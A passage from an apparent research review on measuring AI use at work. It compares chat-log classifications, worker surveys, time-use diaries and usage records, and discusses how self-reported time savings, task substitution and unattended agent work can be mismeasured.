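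A better test is to combine similar activities into broader categories, which should bring the sources closer together if classifiers mostly confuse similar activities. Grouping the 332 activities into 37 categories raises the survey's correlation with ChatGPT from 0.11 to 0.54 and with Claude from 0.34 to 0.54. Using nine categories raises these correlations only slightly more, to 0.58 and 0.56, and the correlation with Copilot stays near 0.2. Confusion between similar activities therefore seems to be part of the problem. But combining activities can't correct mistakes that cross the broader categories, such as counting a manager's memo as documentation when its purpose was to direct staff.

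The survey may also contain mistakes. "Direct organizational operations, activities, or procedures" is vague enough that a manager could tick it after asking AI to do almost anything. Some of its 4.1% may come from respondents who put small, specific requests under this broad heading, which is the reverse of what classifiers do.

Timing probably matters less. The survey ran from August 2025 to May 2026, and Bick and colleagues used an OpenAI release from February 2026, an Anthropic release from March 2025 and Microsoft's data from 2024. If timing were the main reason the rankings differ, the ChatGPT data should match the survey best, but the Claude data match it more closely.

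Newer data could change the numbers. In the September 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Economic Index*, educational tasks had risen from 9.3% to 12.4% of Claude use and scientific tasks from 6.3% to 7.2%. OpenAI's October 2026 update gives monthly shares for every intermediate activity, so researchers can compare ChatGPT use with survey responses from the same months.

### What better labels could settle

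Bick and colleagues suggest labeling chats by basic activity, such as writing, analyzing data or looking something up, instead of using a classifier to infer the purpose. Surveys could ask workers about the same activities. Earlier waves of Bick and colleagues' survey did something similar, and writing ranked first, as it does in the ChatGPT data. If chat logs and surveys still disagreed after using the same short list, researchers could rule out O*NET's mixture of activities and purposes as the cause and look at differences in the users or the number of chats per use. But the label "writing" doesn't show whether people use AI for market reports or legal contracts.

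For that, researchers need to know the user's job. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, come closest. They analyzed more than 800,000 work-related messages from the individual ChatGPT accounts of American users who had given their role when signing up for ChatGPT Business, OpenAI's plan for companies. The users belonged to eight occupational groups, including sales, finance and engineering. Of their messages, 61.5% were about generic activities that most of the groups share, 21.8% were about activities specific to the user's own occupation, and 16.8% were about activities specific to another occupation.

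The large generic share fits what Bick and colleagues propose. It also depends on how Chin and Richmond define "generic", and they put editing in that category by hand.

Their study only partly tests the labeling problem, because the model chose each activity from the text of the messages, and the researchers compared it with the user's occupation afterward. If a salesperson asks ChatGPT to work out the total cost of an offer, the model may label the message "Calculate financial data", which counts as finance work. This activity was among the three most common finance activities in all seven other groups. Chin and Richmond suggest that AI may be letting people take on work that specialists used to do. That may be true, but salespeople have presumably always worked out prices. The researchers reduce the problem by also counting an activity as part of someone's occupation if its description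 is similar enough to one that O*NET lists for that occupation.

A stronger test would be to label the same messages twice, once from the text alone and once with the user's occupation and its O*NET tasks added. If editing fell from 15% of messages to 1% or 2%, the lack of occupation data would explain nearly all of its excess. The classifier would need to be able to choose a task from another occupation, or the labels would miss any real movement of work between jobs. Researchers could also ask some users what each chat was for and compare their answers with both sets of labels.

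### Chat shares as a measure of exposure

Economists have used chat shares to estimate how exposed each occupation is to AI, and then to test whether employment has changed more in the more exposed occupations. Bick and colleagues name four such studies, including one by Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic. Researchers usually assign each chat to a task and then to the occupations that O*NET lists for that task. If a market analyst's request for clearer wording is counted as editing, it raises the exposure score of occupations such as editor but not that of market analysts. A larger sample of chats would make the estimates more precise but would not correct this error.

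*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) similarly treats Anthropic's labels as a record of which O*NET tasks AI performs. By this measure, 555 of 872 occupations have at least one task that AI performs. But chats with a given label may have come from people in other jobs, and a task may lack a label because the classifier assigned its chats to something more generic.

Results also vary with the chats and the method researchers use. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) matched chats from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to O*NET tasks. It found AI use in at least three quarters of tasks for 0.4% of occupations, compared with about 4% in Handa and colleagues' data. Sample size also affects these figures, so the difference doesn't show which method is better.

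In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) tested how much the choice of platform affects a study's conclusions. Using 13.1 million census survey records on American workers from 2015 to 2024, they estimated whether employment fell more after 2022 in occupations with higher exposure scores. They repeated the analysis with ten scores based on different versions of the Claude and Copilot data, keeping the rest of the method the same.

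The largest estimated effect was 1.9 times the smallest. Employment was 0.12 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of exposure using the earliest data release from Claude's consumer chatbot, and 0.22 points lower using the latest. Between those two releases, 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. The estimated effects also had opposite signs depending on whether exposure scores were based on Claude's consumer chatbot or its programming interface for businesses, though the positive effects for businesses weren't statistically distinguishable from zero.

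Yin and Ogut attribute this reversal to differences in who uses the two products. They argue that labeling errors should affect both products in the same way because Anthropic applied the same classifier to both. But businesses also use the programming interface for different tasks and with different numbers of requests per task, and a classifier may make more mistakes on one kind of request than another.

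Another problem is that Yin and Ogut infer users' occupations from the chats. The inference seems to work well for computer and mathematical occupations, since these account for 32% of consumer conversations in their data and around 30% of users in Anthropic's survey. It fails badly for managers, whose sessions it mostly assigns to other occupations. Some of the difference in users that Yin and Ogut measure must therefore come from the labeling errors that Bick and colleagues describe.

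To correct for the mix of users, Yin and Ogut divided each occupation's score by how overrepresented the occupation was on the platform. This reduced the estimated effect on employment by 42% for a score based on Copilot data and by 93% for one based on Claude data, which left the Claude estimate indistinguishable from zero. Statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries had been among the most exposed occupations, but after the correction customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers ranked highest.

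The corrected scores still don't measure use. In Bick and colleagues' survey, only 30% of customer service representatives used AI for their job, about half the share their exposure score predicted. If a score consists only of chat shares, the correction turns it into the occupation's share of employment, which contains no information about AI. The corrected scores can show how sensitive a result is to the mix of users, but they can't replace data on who has adopted AI.

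These errors can mislead researchers in either direction. If companies hired fewer programmers after 2022 because borrowing had become more expensive, a score dominated by programming chats could make the decline look like an effect of AI. If AI reduced hiring in an occupation whose chats are mostly classified as editing or data analysis, researchers using the same score could miss the effect.

With survey adoption rates, researchers don't have to guess the user's job, and Bick and colleagues have published theirs and plan to update them. However, the survey covers only about 14,000 workers, so its rates for small occupations are imprecise. None of Yin and Ogut's platform scores had a correlation above 0.41 with the survey rates. A finding about employment is much more credible if it holds with survey rates and with scores from several platforms than if it depends on a single company's chats.

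## How accurately workers report their AI use and time savings

Survey rates are a useful check on chat logs only if workers report their AI use accurately. Estimates of time saved, such as the 2.2% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, also depend on workers accurately reporting the hours AI saves them. Researchers can test these reports against records of the same people, but few have done so for AI at work. Most of the evidence concerns phones and social media.

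### Reported hours against logged hours

A meta-analysis by Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) in *Nature Human Behaviour* combined 44 studies that measured people's digital media use through both self-reports and logs. The two measures had a correlation of 0.38, so differences in logged use explain only about 14% (0.38²) of the differences in reported use.

Errors this large can hide real relationships. Suppose the true correlation between hours of AI use and job satisfaction is 0.5. If workers report AI use as inaccurately as people report phone use, and their errors are random, a survey would find a correlation of only about 0.19 (0.5 × 0.38).

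Average reports were usually wrong too, even though random errors tend to cancel out in an average. In 49 comparisons, the average report came within 5% of the logged average only three times. Of the other 46, half were too high and half were too low. Overall, reports were 21% higher than logs, with a 95% range from 6% lower to 54% higher. Researchers therefore can't correct reported hours of AI use with a standard factor taken from phone studies.

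Self-reports can also rank people in roughly the right order but get the amounts badly wrong. In one study of 45 people, the average was 73 minutes in self-reports and four minutes in logs, yet the correlation between the two measures was 0.87.

Logs also have errors, since some count apps running in the background as active use, and a log of one device misses the others. Most of the comparisons concerned phones, and only one of the 66 correlations concerned computers. Parry and colleagues explain that people have most trouble recalling frequent, short activities mixed in with others, which describes much AI use at work, although AI use could be easier to remember because people usually have to type a request. The market analyst will probably remember that a chatbot drafted the monthly report, but not how many minutes 20 quick questions took. Answers about whether people use AI for a task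 are therefore probably more reliable than answers about hours, although the meta-analysis didn't test yes-or-no questions.

### Expected, felt and measured speed

People find it harder to judge how much time AI saves them than to remember how long they used it. METR tested such judgments in a randomized trial between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 participants were experienced programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years.

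Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so they couldn't pick easier ones to do with AI. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and reported how long each had taken. At the end, they estimated how much AI had changed their speed.

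| | Change in time per task when AI was available |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterward | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

Suppose a task takes an hour without AI. With AI, it would take about 71 minutes, but a typical developer would believe that AI had cut the time by 20%, and so would estimate that the task would have taken 89 minutes without it. In a survey, that developer would report saving 18 minutes, even though using AI had added about 11 minutes.

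The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest, since their forecasts for individual tasks had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times. They also reported the measured times themselves. They could report how long a task had just taken, but they misjudged how long it would have taken under the other condition.

Screen recordings offer a possible reason. Researchers labeled 143 hours of them by hand, at a resolution of about ten seconds, by activity, such as writing code, searching for information or prompting AI. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching, and a larger share prompting, waiting for answers, reviewing them and doing nothing visible on screen. Developers may have noticed that they were writing less code but overlooked the many short periods they spent on these other activities. Some also said that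 AI made the work less tiring, which could make it feel faster.

The slowdown finding is now dated, because it applied to early-2025 tools. It was also limited to people who knew their projects extremely well, and its 95% range ran from 2% to 39%. Workers may not always overestimate how much AI helps them. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* describes an earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues in which programmers built a simple web server. Those with an AI assistant were 55.8% faster, and participants underestimated the gain.

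### METR's later work

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. According to METR's (2026) February update, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. The uncertainty ranges run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include no effect.

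METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. It is now considering shorter, better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it.

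*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates the overall time saving in this trial at 6%, much lower than the developers' own estimates. This gap is weaker evidence of exaggeration than the first trial provided. The developers may have been thinking of all their work, including tasks they had withheld from the trial because AI helped so much with them.

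The second trial also had a new reporting problem. Developers often worked on something else while an AI agent finished a task, which made it hard for some of them to say how long that task had taken.

Estimates of time savings based on usage records can be higher than workers' own estimates. In an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) collected 5,305 sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code in January 2026. METR used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work, then divided this by the time the staff member had spent. The resulting speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. Several staff members also estimated their own speedup at the end of the day or the next morning, and all of their estimates were lower than those based on the session records.

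The staff's estimates were probably more accurate than the model's. The staff knew their own specialties, whereas the model based its estimates on a general engineer and could count a second attempt at a failed task as new work. METR treats the model's figures as a soft upper limit. But nobody timed the same work without AI, so the comparison can't show how accurate the staff were.

Workers' answers depend heavily on how a question is worded. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the medians on three questions about the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. For one of these, they estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. An answer of 1.4 months would mean that AI saved 29% of the time, and 2 months would mean it saved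 half.

Workers' estimates of speed and value can differ without either being wrong. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a day, even though the chart adds little to the project. But METR designed two of the value questions to give equivalent answers, and respondents' answers to them still differed.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans toward the explanation that its staff knew about the 2025 trial and lowered their estimates because of it, though they may also do different work or have lowered their estimates too much. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email took part, so the sample is a poor guide to technical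 workers in general.

### Interviews and chats

People may also misjudge how much of the work they hand over. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) published the results of 1,250 interviews that a version of Claude conducted with professionals. In the interviews, 65% of participants described AI's main role in their work as augmentation and 35% as automation. Of the Claude conversations that Anthropic had most recently analyzed, 47% were augmentation and 49% were automation, with the rest unclassified.

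This could mean that people exaggerate how collaborative their use is, but there are other explanations. Anthropic recruited the interviewees through crowdworking platforms and did not match their answers to their chats, so they may work differently from the people in the logs. Interviewees may also use other companies' chatbots for different tasks. And the logs don't record how much people rewrite Claude's drafts after the chat ends.

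The two sets of percentages also measure different things, since one is a share of people and the other is a share of conversations. Suppose that 65 people mostly collaborate with AI and have ten conversations each, while 35 mostly delegate and have 20 each. If every conversation follows its user's main pattern, 48% of the 1,350 conversations are collaborative and 52% are automated. The gap between 65% and 48% is about as large as the one Anthropic found, even though everyone in this example reports their use accurately.

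### Ten hours a week at JetBrains

*The AI Era's Lines of Code* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) uses both records and a survey from the software company JetBrains. The records cover five weeks of token spending by 404 engineers. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, and companies pay per token. The survey had 412 respondents, about 16% of the staff.

In 91% of their evaluations of the company's two coding agents, technical staff reported that the agent had saved them time in the past week. The median reported saving was ten hours. If that is right, the work of a 40-hour week would have taken 50 hours without the agent.

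The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't link its answers to records of each engineer's token use or work. They therefore couldn't check whether engineers who claimed to save 20 hours used AI more, or finished more work, than those who claimed five.

Even with a link, token records would be a poor test of time saved. Among weeks in which engineers saved similar numbers of code changes, spending at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th. When an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they saved only about 10% more code changes. Some of the extra use may have been wasted, but engineers also used the agents for research, planning and data analysis, which may never produce a code change.

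The reported hours also don't measure the company's net saving. Of the 299 people asked about it who answered, 55% had handled material they suspected a colleague had made with AI, and they spent an average of 1.6 hours a week on it. The question about hours saved covered only the respondent's own tool, so it didn't subtract this time. In 58% of the evaluations of coding agents, respondents said they had taken on work in the past month that they would otherwise have skipped, and hours "saved" on such work don't free any time.

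Researchers can link survey answers to usage records without revealing who said what. Anthropic did this in its 2026 user survey by sampling up to 20 of each person's recent sessions. Anthropic asked people what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own, which is a judgment of AI's abilities rather than a report of use. The same method could compare reported hours with logged hours, at least for people who use only Claude.

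### Where the errors come from

Memory causes errors in both directions. People may underestimate how much they use AI because they forget many short requests, and they may overestimate the time saved because they remember one impressive result. Parry and colleagues found an even split between over- and underreporting, which is a reason not to assume that either effect is always stronger.

Rounding also distorts reported savings. The quartiles of hours saved at JetBrains were 5, 10 and 20, which suggests that people were estimating roughly. Rounding to the nearest hour makes little difference to someone who saves ten hours, but someone who saves 20 minutes and answers "one hour" to avoid answering zero reports three times the actual saving. Rounding therefore probably inflates small savings, while its effect on larger ones is harder to predict.

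A bigger difficulty is that workers usually have no clear idea how long a task would have taken without AI, and they have less to compare with the longer they go without doing it unaided. METR's first trial suggests that workers overestimate their savings as a result, while Peng and colleagues' experiment suggests that they underestimate them. Overestimates seem more likely today because people increasingly use AI for work they would never have done by hand, and may count the hours it would have taken as saved.

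Some workers hide their AI use, which lowers reported use and probably reported savings. In Anthropic's interviews, 69% of professionals in the general sample mentioned the stigma of using AI at work, and a fact-checker said, "I don't tell anyone my process". *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 knowledge workers. Some of them saw successfully removing the signs of AI as proof of their expertise. The paper also cites a survey in which 53% of employees didn't disclose their use to their employer. But the interviewees did tell researchers about their AI use, so people who hide it from a manager may still report it in an anonymous survey, and the undercount is probably larger when the employer asks.

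Some workers are instead under pressure to show that they use AI. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Salesforce has set minimum monthly spending on AI, and a Meta employee built a dashboard on which coworkers competed to use the most tokens. Where using AI looks like a sign of a good employee, people have a reason to exaggerate both their use and their time savings. They may also run AI unnecessarily, which would inflate the logs that researchers might use to check their answers. The evidence of such gaming is still anecdotal.

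Changes in these pressures could look like changes in AI use. If half of workers use AI but a fifth of them hide it, a survey will find that 40% of workers use it. If only a tenth hide it a year later, the survey will find 45%, even though actual use hasn't changed.

Finally, people don't report AI use they don't notice, or any time it saves or wastes. Such use is hard to avoid even in an experiment. In METR's first trial, developers could use search engines on tasks where AI was not allowed, although some search engines use AI in the background.

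### What diaries and prompts would fix

Time-use diaries and random prompts would reduce memory errors most, because people have much less to remember. Prompts also help when agents work in parallel, because people only have to report what they are doing themselves and whether AI has done any of it.

Experience sampling and time-use diaries also reduce rounding, because experience-sampling prompts don't ask people to estimate hours and the hours in a diary must add up to 24. In METR's 2026 survey, the most common sign of careless answers was that a respondent's activities added up to at least 150% of their working time, even at the low end of each range they chose. An interviewer filling in a diary with the respondent would have caught this.

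Self-reports can only partly capture AI use that workers don't notice. Questions that mention email summaries or automatic meeting notes may help people recognize them as AI, but software records would be more reliable for features that run in the background.

Neither method does much to reduce concealment or the pressure to claim savings. A worker who hides AI use from an employer may be even less willing to record it hour by hour, especially on a company phone. Keeping answers confidential and keeping the employer out of data collection both matter more here than when the questions are asked.

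Diaries and experience-sampling prompts also can't show how long a task would have taken without AI. The developers in METR's first trial did some tasks with AI and others without it, and recorded the time for each, much as they would in a diary. Afterward, they still believed that AI had made them faster.

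## Telling substitution from assistance

Workers can misjudge how much time AI saves them, so their impressions alone can't show whether it has taken over a task. Suppose the market analyst's monthly report now takes two hours instead of ten. Researchers need to answer four questions before concluding that AI has replaced eight hours of human work.

| Question | What could answer it | What else might explain the change |
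|---|---|---|
| Who did the task before? | Surveys that ask directly, or an employer's invoices and staffing records | Nobody: the report is new work |
| How many human hours did it take before and after? | Diaries and random prompts that record tasks, or software records for work on a computer | A colleague now does part of the work |
| How much did people produce? | Software records that count documents or code changes, or survey questions about output | The report is a fifth as long |
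| What happened to similar workers without AI? | Any method that covers both groups, combined with random assignment or a gradual rollout | A better sales database saved the time |

Researchers can't answer any of these questions from chat logs alone, even if the logs show that the analyst handed over the whole report, because the logs contain nothing from before the analyst began using AI.

An estimate of the hours AI replaces has to count everyone who works on the task. If an analyst spends eight fewer hours on a report, but a manager spends three hours correcting figures the analyst no longer checks, AI has replaced five hours of work.

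### Tasks that people used to give to someone else

Few surveys include a question about who did the work before AI. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports on one that does. In July 2026, the research group and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed American adults about ten O*NET tasks, such as analyzing data and maintaining records. One question was whether AI now handles all or nearly all of a task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. 20% said yes for at least one of the ten tasks. Data analysis was the most common (7.1% of respondents), ahead of reading documents for work (5.7%) and record-keeping (5.3%).

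This question comes closer to measuring substitution than a question about AI use, because it establishes that a person used to do the work. But it doesn't measure how much work that person lost. Suppose five analysts share a contractor who cleans their data for two hours a month, and an AI agent takes over the cleaning. All five can truthfully answer yes, although AI has replaced only two hours of work a month. The question also leaves out work that respondents used to do themselves.

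AI seldom does most of a task. Among workers who design computer systems or software, 10% said AI does all or most of that work. The share was below 7% for each of the other nine tasks. Yet 7.1% of respondents said AI had taken over data analysis from someone else. Both findings can be true if AI does the part of the analysis that respondents used to pass on to others, and respondents still do the rest themselves.

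Epoch AI also found that workers reported saving time in 37% of cases when AI did part of a task, and in 53% when it did most or all of it. In both situations, about one in six tasks took longer than before. Some workers who reported no saving after handing over most or all of a task may have spent the time checking the result. Others may have done the task more often or better, in which case AI could have replaced human work in writing each report, for example, without reducing the total hours spent on reports.

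Workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, made larger revisions to 27%, and mostly redid 5%. These figures are weak evidence of how much time workers spent, because an analyst may spend an hour checking a report and find nothing to change. Epoch AI found no consistent relationship between the amount of editing and the time saved.

An earlier poll, in March, asked about replaced tasks more generally. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports that, among employed people who used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, 27% said AI had replaced some of their existing tasks and 21% said they had started new ones because of it. About half of American adults had used AI in the past week, and half of the employed users were in this group. If employed people use AI about as often as other adults, the 27% comes to roughly 7% of all workers, so it can't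 be compared with the 20% from July.

Epoch AI illustrates task replacement with an employee who has AI summarize a document instead of reading it. This saves time, but the employee may learn less from the summary. AI has substituted for the reading only if the summary is good enough for the job.

There are also signs that outside suppliers are losing work. In Anthropic's 2026 user survey, 27% of respondents reported savings on services they would otherwise have to buy. But Claude's users are far from typical workers, and respondents may count services they would never have paid for.

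### Hours and output together

In a November 2026 Gallup survey, frequent AI users said they spend less time searching and writing than before they began using AI, but most noticed no change in collaboration or mental effort (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). Writing and searching are also the most common uses of AI, with 51% of AI users using it for writing and editing and 49% for search or research. Similarly, in the Copilot experiment, time on email fell but time in meetings didn't. However, less time spent writing amounts to substitution only if the amount and quality of the writing stay the same.

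Suh and Oh asked about hours and output separately. In May and June 2025, they surveyed 5,512 Korean workers, showing each a list of tasks suited to their occupation. For each task they do, workers reported how generative AI had changed the weekly hours it takes. They also estimated their current output, taking their output before AI as 100. The next table uses invented figures for the analyst's reports to show why both answers matter.

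| Weekly hours on reports | Output (before AI = 100) | Human time per report |
|---|---|---|
| From 10 to 8 | 100 | 20% less |
| Still 10 | 125 | 20% less |
| From 10 to 12 | 150 | 20% less |
| From 10 to 8 | 80 | No change |

AI can replace a fifth of the human time per report whether the analyst's total hours fall, stay the same or rise. If hours and output fall together, the analyst is working fewer hours because they are writing fewer reports.

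Working time fell by an average of 3.8% among people who had used AI in the previous week, and by 1.4% across all workers. About half of the AI users saw almost no change. On average, about 70% of a person's time savings came from a single task, so a survey that measures only the whole week's savings can't show where AI replaced work. The largest reduction was 11.8%, for problem-solving and data analysis. Of the 156 tasks with at least 30 respondents, 140 took less time and ten took more. Those ten mainly involved physical coordination or customer complaints.

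Time savings and changes in output were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.008. If the answers are accurate, this looks like substitution, because hours fell without a matching fall in output.

The answers about output may not be very accurate, though. Over a third of users (36.1%) said their output had fallen, surprisingly many for a tool that saves time. Some may have misunderstood the question or forgotten how much they used to produce. Such errors could hide a real link between saving time and producing more. The survey also had no comparison group, and workers had to judge how much of the change was due to AI.

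### Why a faster task may not shorten the day

An analyst who finishes a report eight hours sooner will probably still work 40 hours that week, because the employment contract sets the hours. The saved time may go to a second report, training new staff or reading the news. Suh and Oh conclude that Korean workers used the saved time mainly for leisure on the job, but the share of work time that users spent on leisure rose by only 1.3 percentage points. If people stay at work for the same hours and are active for at least 80% of that time, a saving of 3.8% should free at least three percentage points. More than half of the saved time therefore seems to have gone elsewhere, perhaps to shorter hours, unless the answers are inconsistent.

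Some people use AI to do work they wouldn't have done before. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), people in the best-paid and worst-paid occupations reported the largest productivity gains, most often from taking on new tasks. An analyst who starts building interactive charts with AI may become much more productive without anyone else working fewer hours.

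*The goal can’t simply be AI usage* (Moore, 2026) describes a report that found AI users working up to 90 extra minutes a day. AI could still be substituting for some of their work, since it could save two hours on one task while a manager adds three hours of other work. The finding also doesn't show that AI lengthened the day, because people with too much to do have more reason to use it.

Substitution may reduce total hours only when someone leaves. If five analysts each save eight hours a week, their employer could decide not to replace the next one to quit. The four who remain might still work 40 hours each, so their diaries would show no drop in hours. Researchers would need staffing records to see that the team now works 160 hours a week instead of 200. They would also need to know how many reports the team writes, and whether similar teams without AI shrank too.

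### Agents that work unattended

An AI agent can work for hours on a single request. The analyst might spend five minutes asking an agent to clean a month of sales data, let it run for three hours and then spend ten minutes checking the result. A log would show three hours of work by the agent, while a detailed diary would show 15 minutes of work by the analyst. The amount of human work replaced depends on how long a person would have taken to clean the data, which neither figure measures. If a newer agent did the cleaning in an hour, the log would show two hours less AI work, even though the agent had replaced just as much human work.

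Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, measured how long OpenAI's agent Codex ran for different users. Among OpenAI employees who used it on June 11, 2026, the median total that day was 2.5 hours and the 99th percentile was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents running day and night. The totals count the time of simultaneous agents separately and include pauses of up to 30 minutes between responses.

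OpenAI's staff are unusual users because they know the tools well and can use them without limits. In the week before June 11, 28.6% of them had at least five agents running at once. Outside the company, about two thirds of Codex users never ran two agents at once, and the median user ran Codex only intermittently. But the share of individual Codex users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

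Those estimates of human time are more useful than the running times for studying substitution. But an automated system makes them from the requests, and a request for a day's work doesn't show that the agent succeeded or that anyone would otherwise have spent the day on it.

Most of the work people give to Claude Code is much shorter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines a turn as the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes a few months earlier. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that a typical session has about four turns and that each prompt sets off about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. At 45 seconds each, four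 turns come to three minutes of AI work.

Both companies' figures probably leave out much of the least supervised work. Johnston and colleagues excluded runs started by batch scripts, and Anthropic studied only interactive sessions, although it says other use makes up a substantial share of activity. If the analyst's company schedules an agent to clean the sales data every night, that unsupervised work may be missing from data like these.

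How often people appear to step in also depends on whether researchers count approvals or interruptions. According to Anthropic, new Claude Code users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving every step and started intervening when something went wrong.

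Other studies count objections and corrections. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, users pushed back against the agent's work after about 46% of prompts. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) examined code changes submitted by GitHub's coding agent and found a median of two rounds of exchange with the agent when developers stepped in. Developers sometimes gave the agent the same problem several times, so counting its submissions can overstate how many problems it worked on.

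None of these figures measures how much time the person spends on the task. A user who doesn't interrupt the agent may be watching every step or doing something else. If the agent finishes at 2:00 and the analyst's next message arrives at 2:20, you can't tell from the log whether the analyst spent those 20 minutes checking the data or talking to a colleague.

An agent can also handle most cases without replacing most of the labor. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) explains that if people keep 20% of the cases, and those cases used to take twice as long as average, they keep 40% of the work. People also have to review the agent's work, correct its mistakes and maintain the system. In an invented example, a company receives 100 complaints a month and an agent answers 80 of them.

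| Work | Human hours a month |
|---|---|
| All 100 complaints, before the agent | 50 |
| The 20 hardest complaints, which people still handle | 20 |
| Reviewing the agent's 80 answers, at six minutes each | 8 |
| Correcting the agent's mistakes | 2 |
| Maintaining the agent | 5 |
| Total with the agent | 35 |

An AI agent might answer 80% of complaints but reduce human work by only 30%. To detect this difference, researchers would have to follow each complaint from start to finish. *The Last Human Gate* proposes giving every case one identifier that stays the same across teams and suppliers. Without it, five hours of maintenance by an outside company might be mistaken for time saved by AI.

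### One day in five records

On one invented Tuesday, AI plays a part in three of the analyst's tasks:

- A section of the monthly report used to take three hours. The analyst now spends 25 minutes on it with a chatbot and another 95 minutes checking and rewriting, which saves an hour.
- An agent spends three hours cleaning sales data, which used to take a contractor six hours. The analyst spends 15 minutes giving instructions and checking the result.
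- Meeting software writes the notes that the analyst used to spend 20 minutes typing up.

If the results are as good as before, AI has saved seven hours and five minutes of human work. The contractor would have worked six of those hours. The analyst saved an hour and 20 minutes, spent 15 of those minutes on the agent, and still works an eight-hour day.

| Method | Report | Data cleaning | Meeting notes |
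|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | A conversation, perhaps labeled as editing | A three-hour session, if the data include agents | Probably nothing, because the notes don't involve a chat |
| Software records | 25 minutes in a browser, then time in Word | 15 minutes in the agent's window, or more if the agent's clicks count as the analyst's | 20 minutes less in Word than after earlier meetings |
| Task-list survey | The analyst uses AI to prepare research reports | Possibly nothing, since cleaning data was the contractor's job | Nothing, unless the analyst thinks of the software as AI |
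| American time-use diary | "Work, main job" | "Work, main job" | "Work, main job" |
| Experience sampling, six random prompts | A 27% chance of a prompt during the chat | A 17% chance of a prompt while the analyst is dealing with the agent | Nothing, unless a prompt arrives during the meeting and asks about AI working in the background |

At least one of the six prompts has a 94% chance of arriving while the agent is running. But the analyst will probably be doing something else then, and may answer that AI isn't involved. Asking whether any AI is working for them in the background would reveal the agent, though the answer should count as machine time, not as time the analyst spends using AI.

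None of the five records includes the contractor's six hours. Even if the contractor took part in a time-use survey, the diary wouldn't show why they had less work that day. Epoch AI's question about coworkers and contractors would reveal that someone lost the task, and the contractor's old invoices could show how many hours the task used to take.

Records of a hospital nurse's day would miss even more. Suppose that during a 12-hour shift, the nurse spends three minutes on a private phone asking a chatbot about a drug. AI also drafts the notes for the next shift, which the nurse used to write in 40 minutes and now checks in ten. Meanwhile, an automated system spends four hours calling discharged patients, which used to be a clerk's job.

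Consumer chat logs would contain only the question about the drug, and a classifier might label it a personal health question. The hospital's software would show 30 minutes less work on notes, but not whether the nurse spent them with patients. In a task-list survey, the nurse might report using AI for record-keeping but would have no reason to mention the calls. An American time-use diary would show a long stretch of "work, main job", perhaps with a meal break. Random prompts would often come when the nurse couldn't answer. Researchers would need the hospital's call records and the clerk's old schedules to find the largest saving.

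### Linking logs to diaries

Researchers could fill many of these gaps by collecting several kinds of records from the same people. Anthropic already links survey answers to chat logs. Each month, it invites a small random group of users who have had a personal account for at least two weeks to take the survey (Anthropic, 2026). For the first results, it linked answers to usage from mid-May to early June and excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions.

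A diary would add the time people themselves spend on each task. Participants could record their tasks for a week and agree to let the AI company attach the time and category of each session. Researchers could then see, for example, that an analyst spent 15 minutes on a three-hour agent session, and what the analyst did in the meantime. To study change, they would have to follow the same people over time, whereas Anthropic invites a new group each month. They would also need people who don't use AI, who would have to be recruited from outside the company's users.

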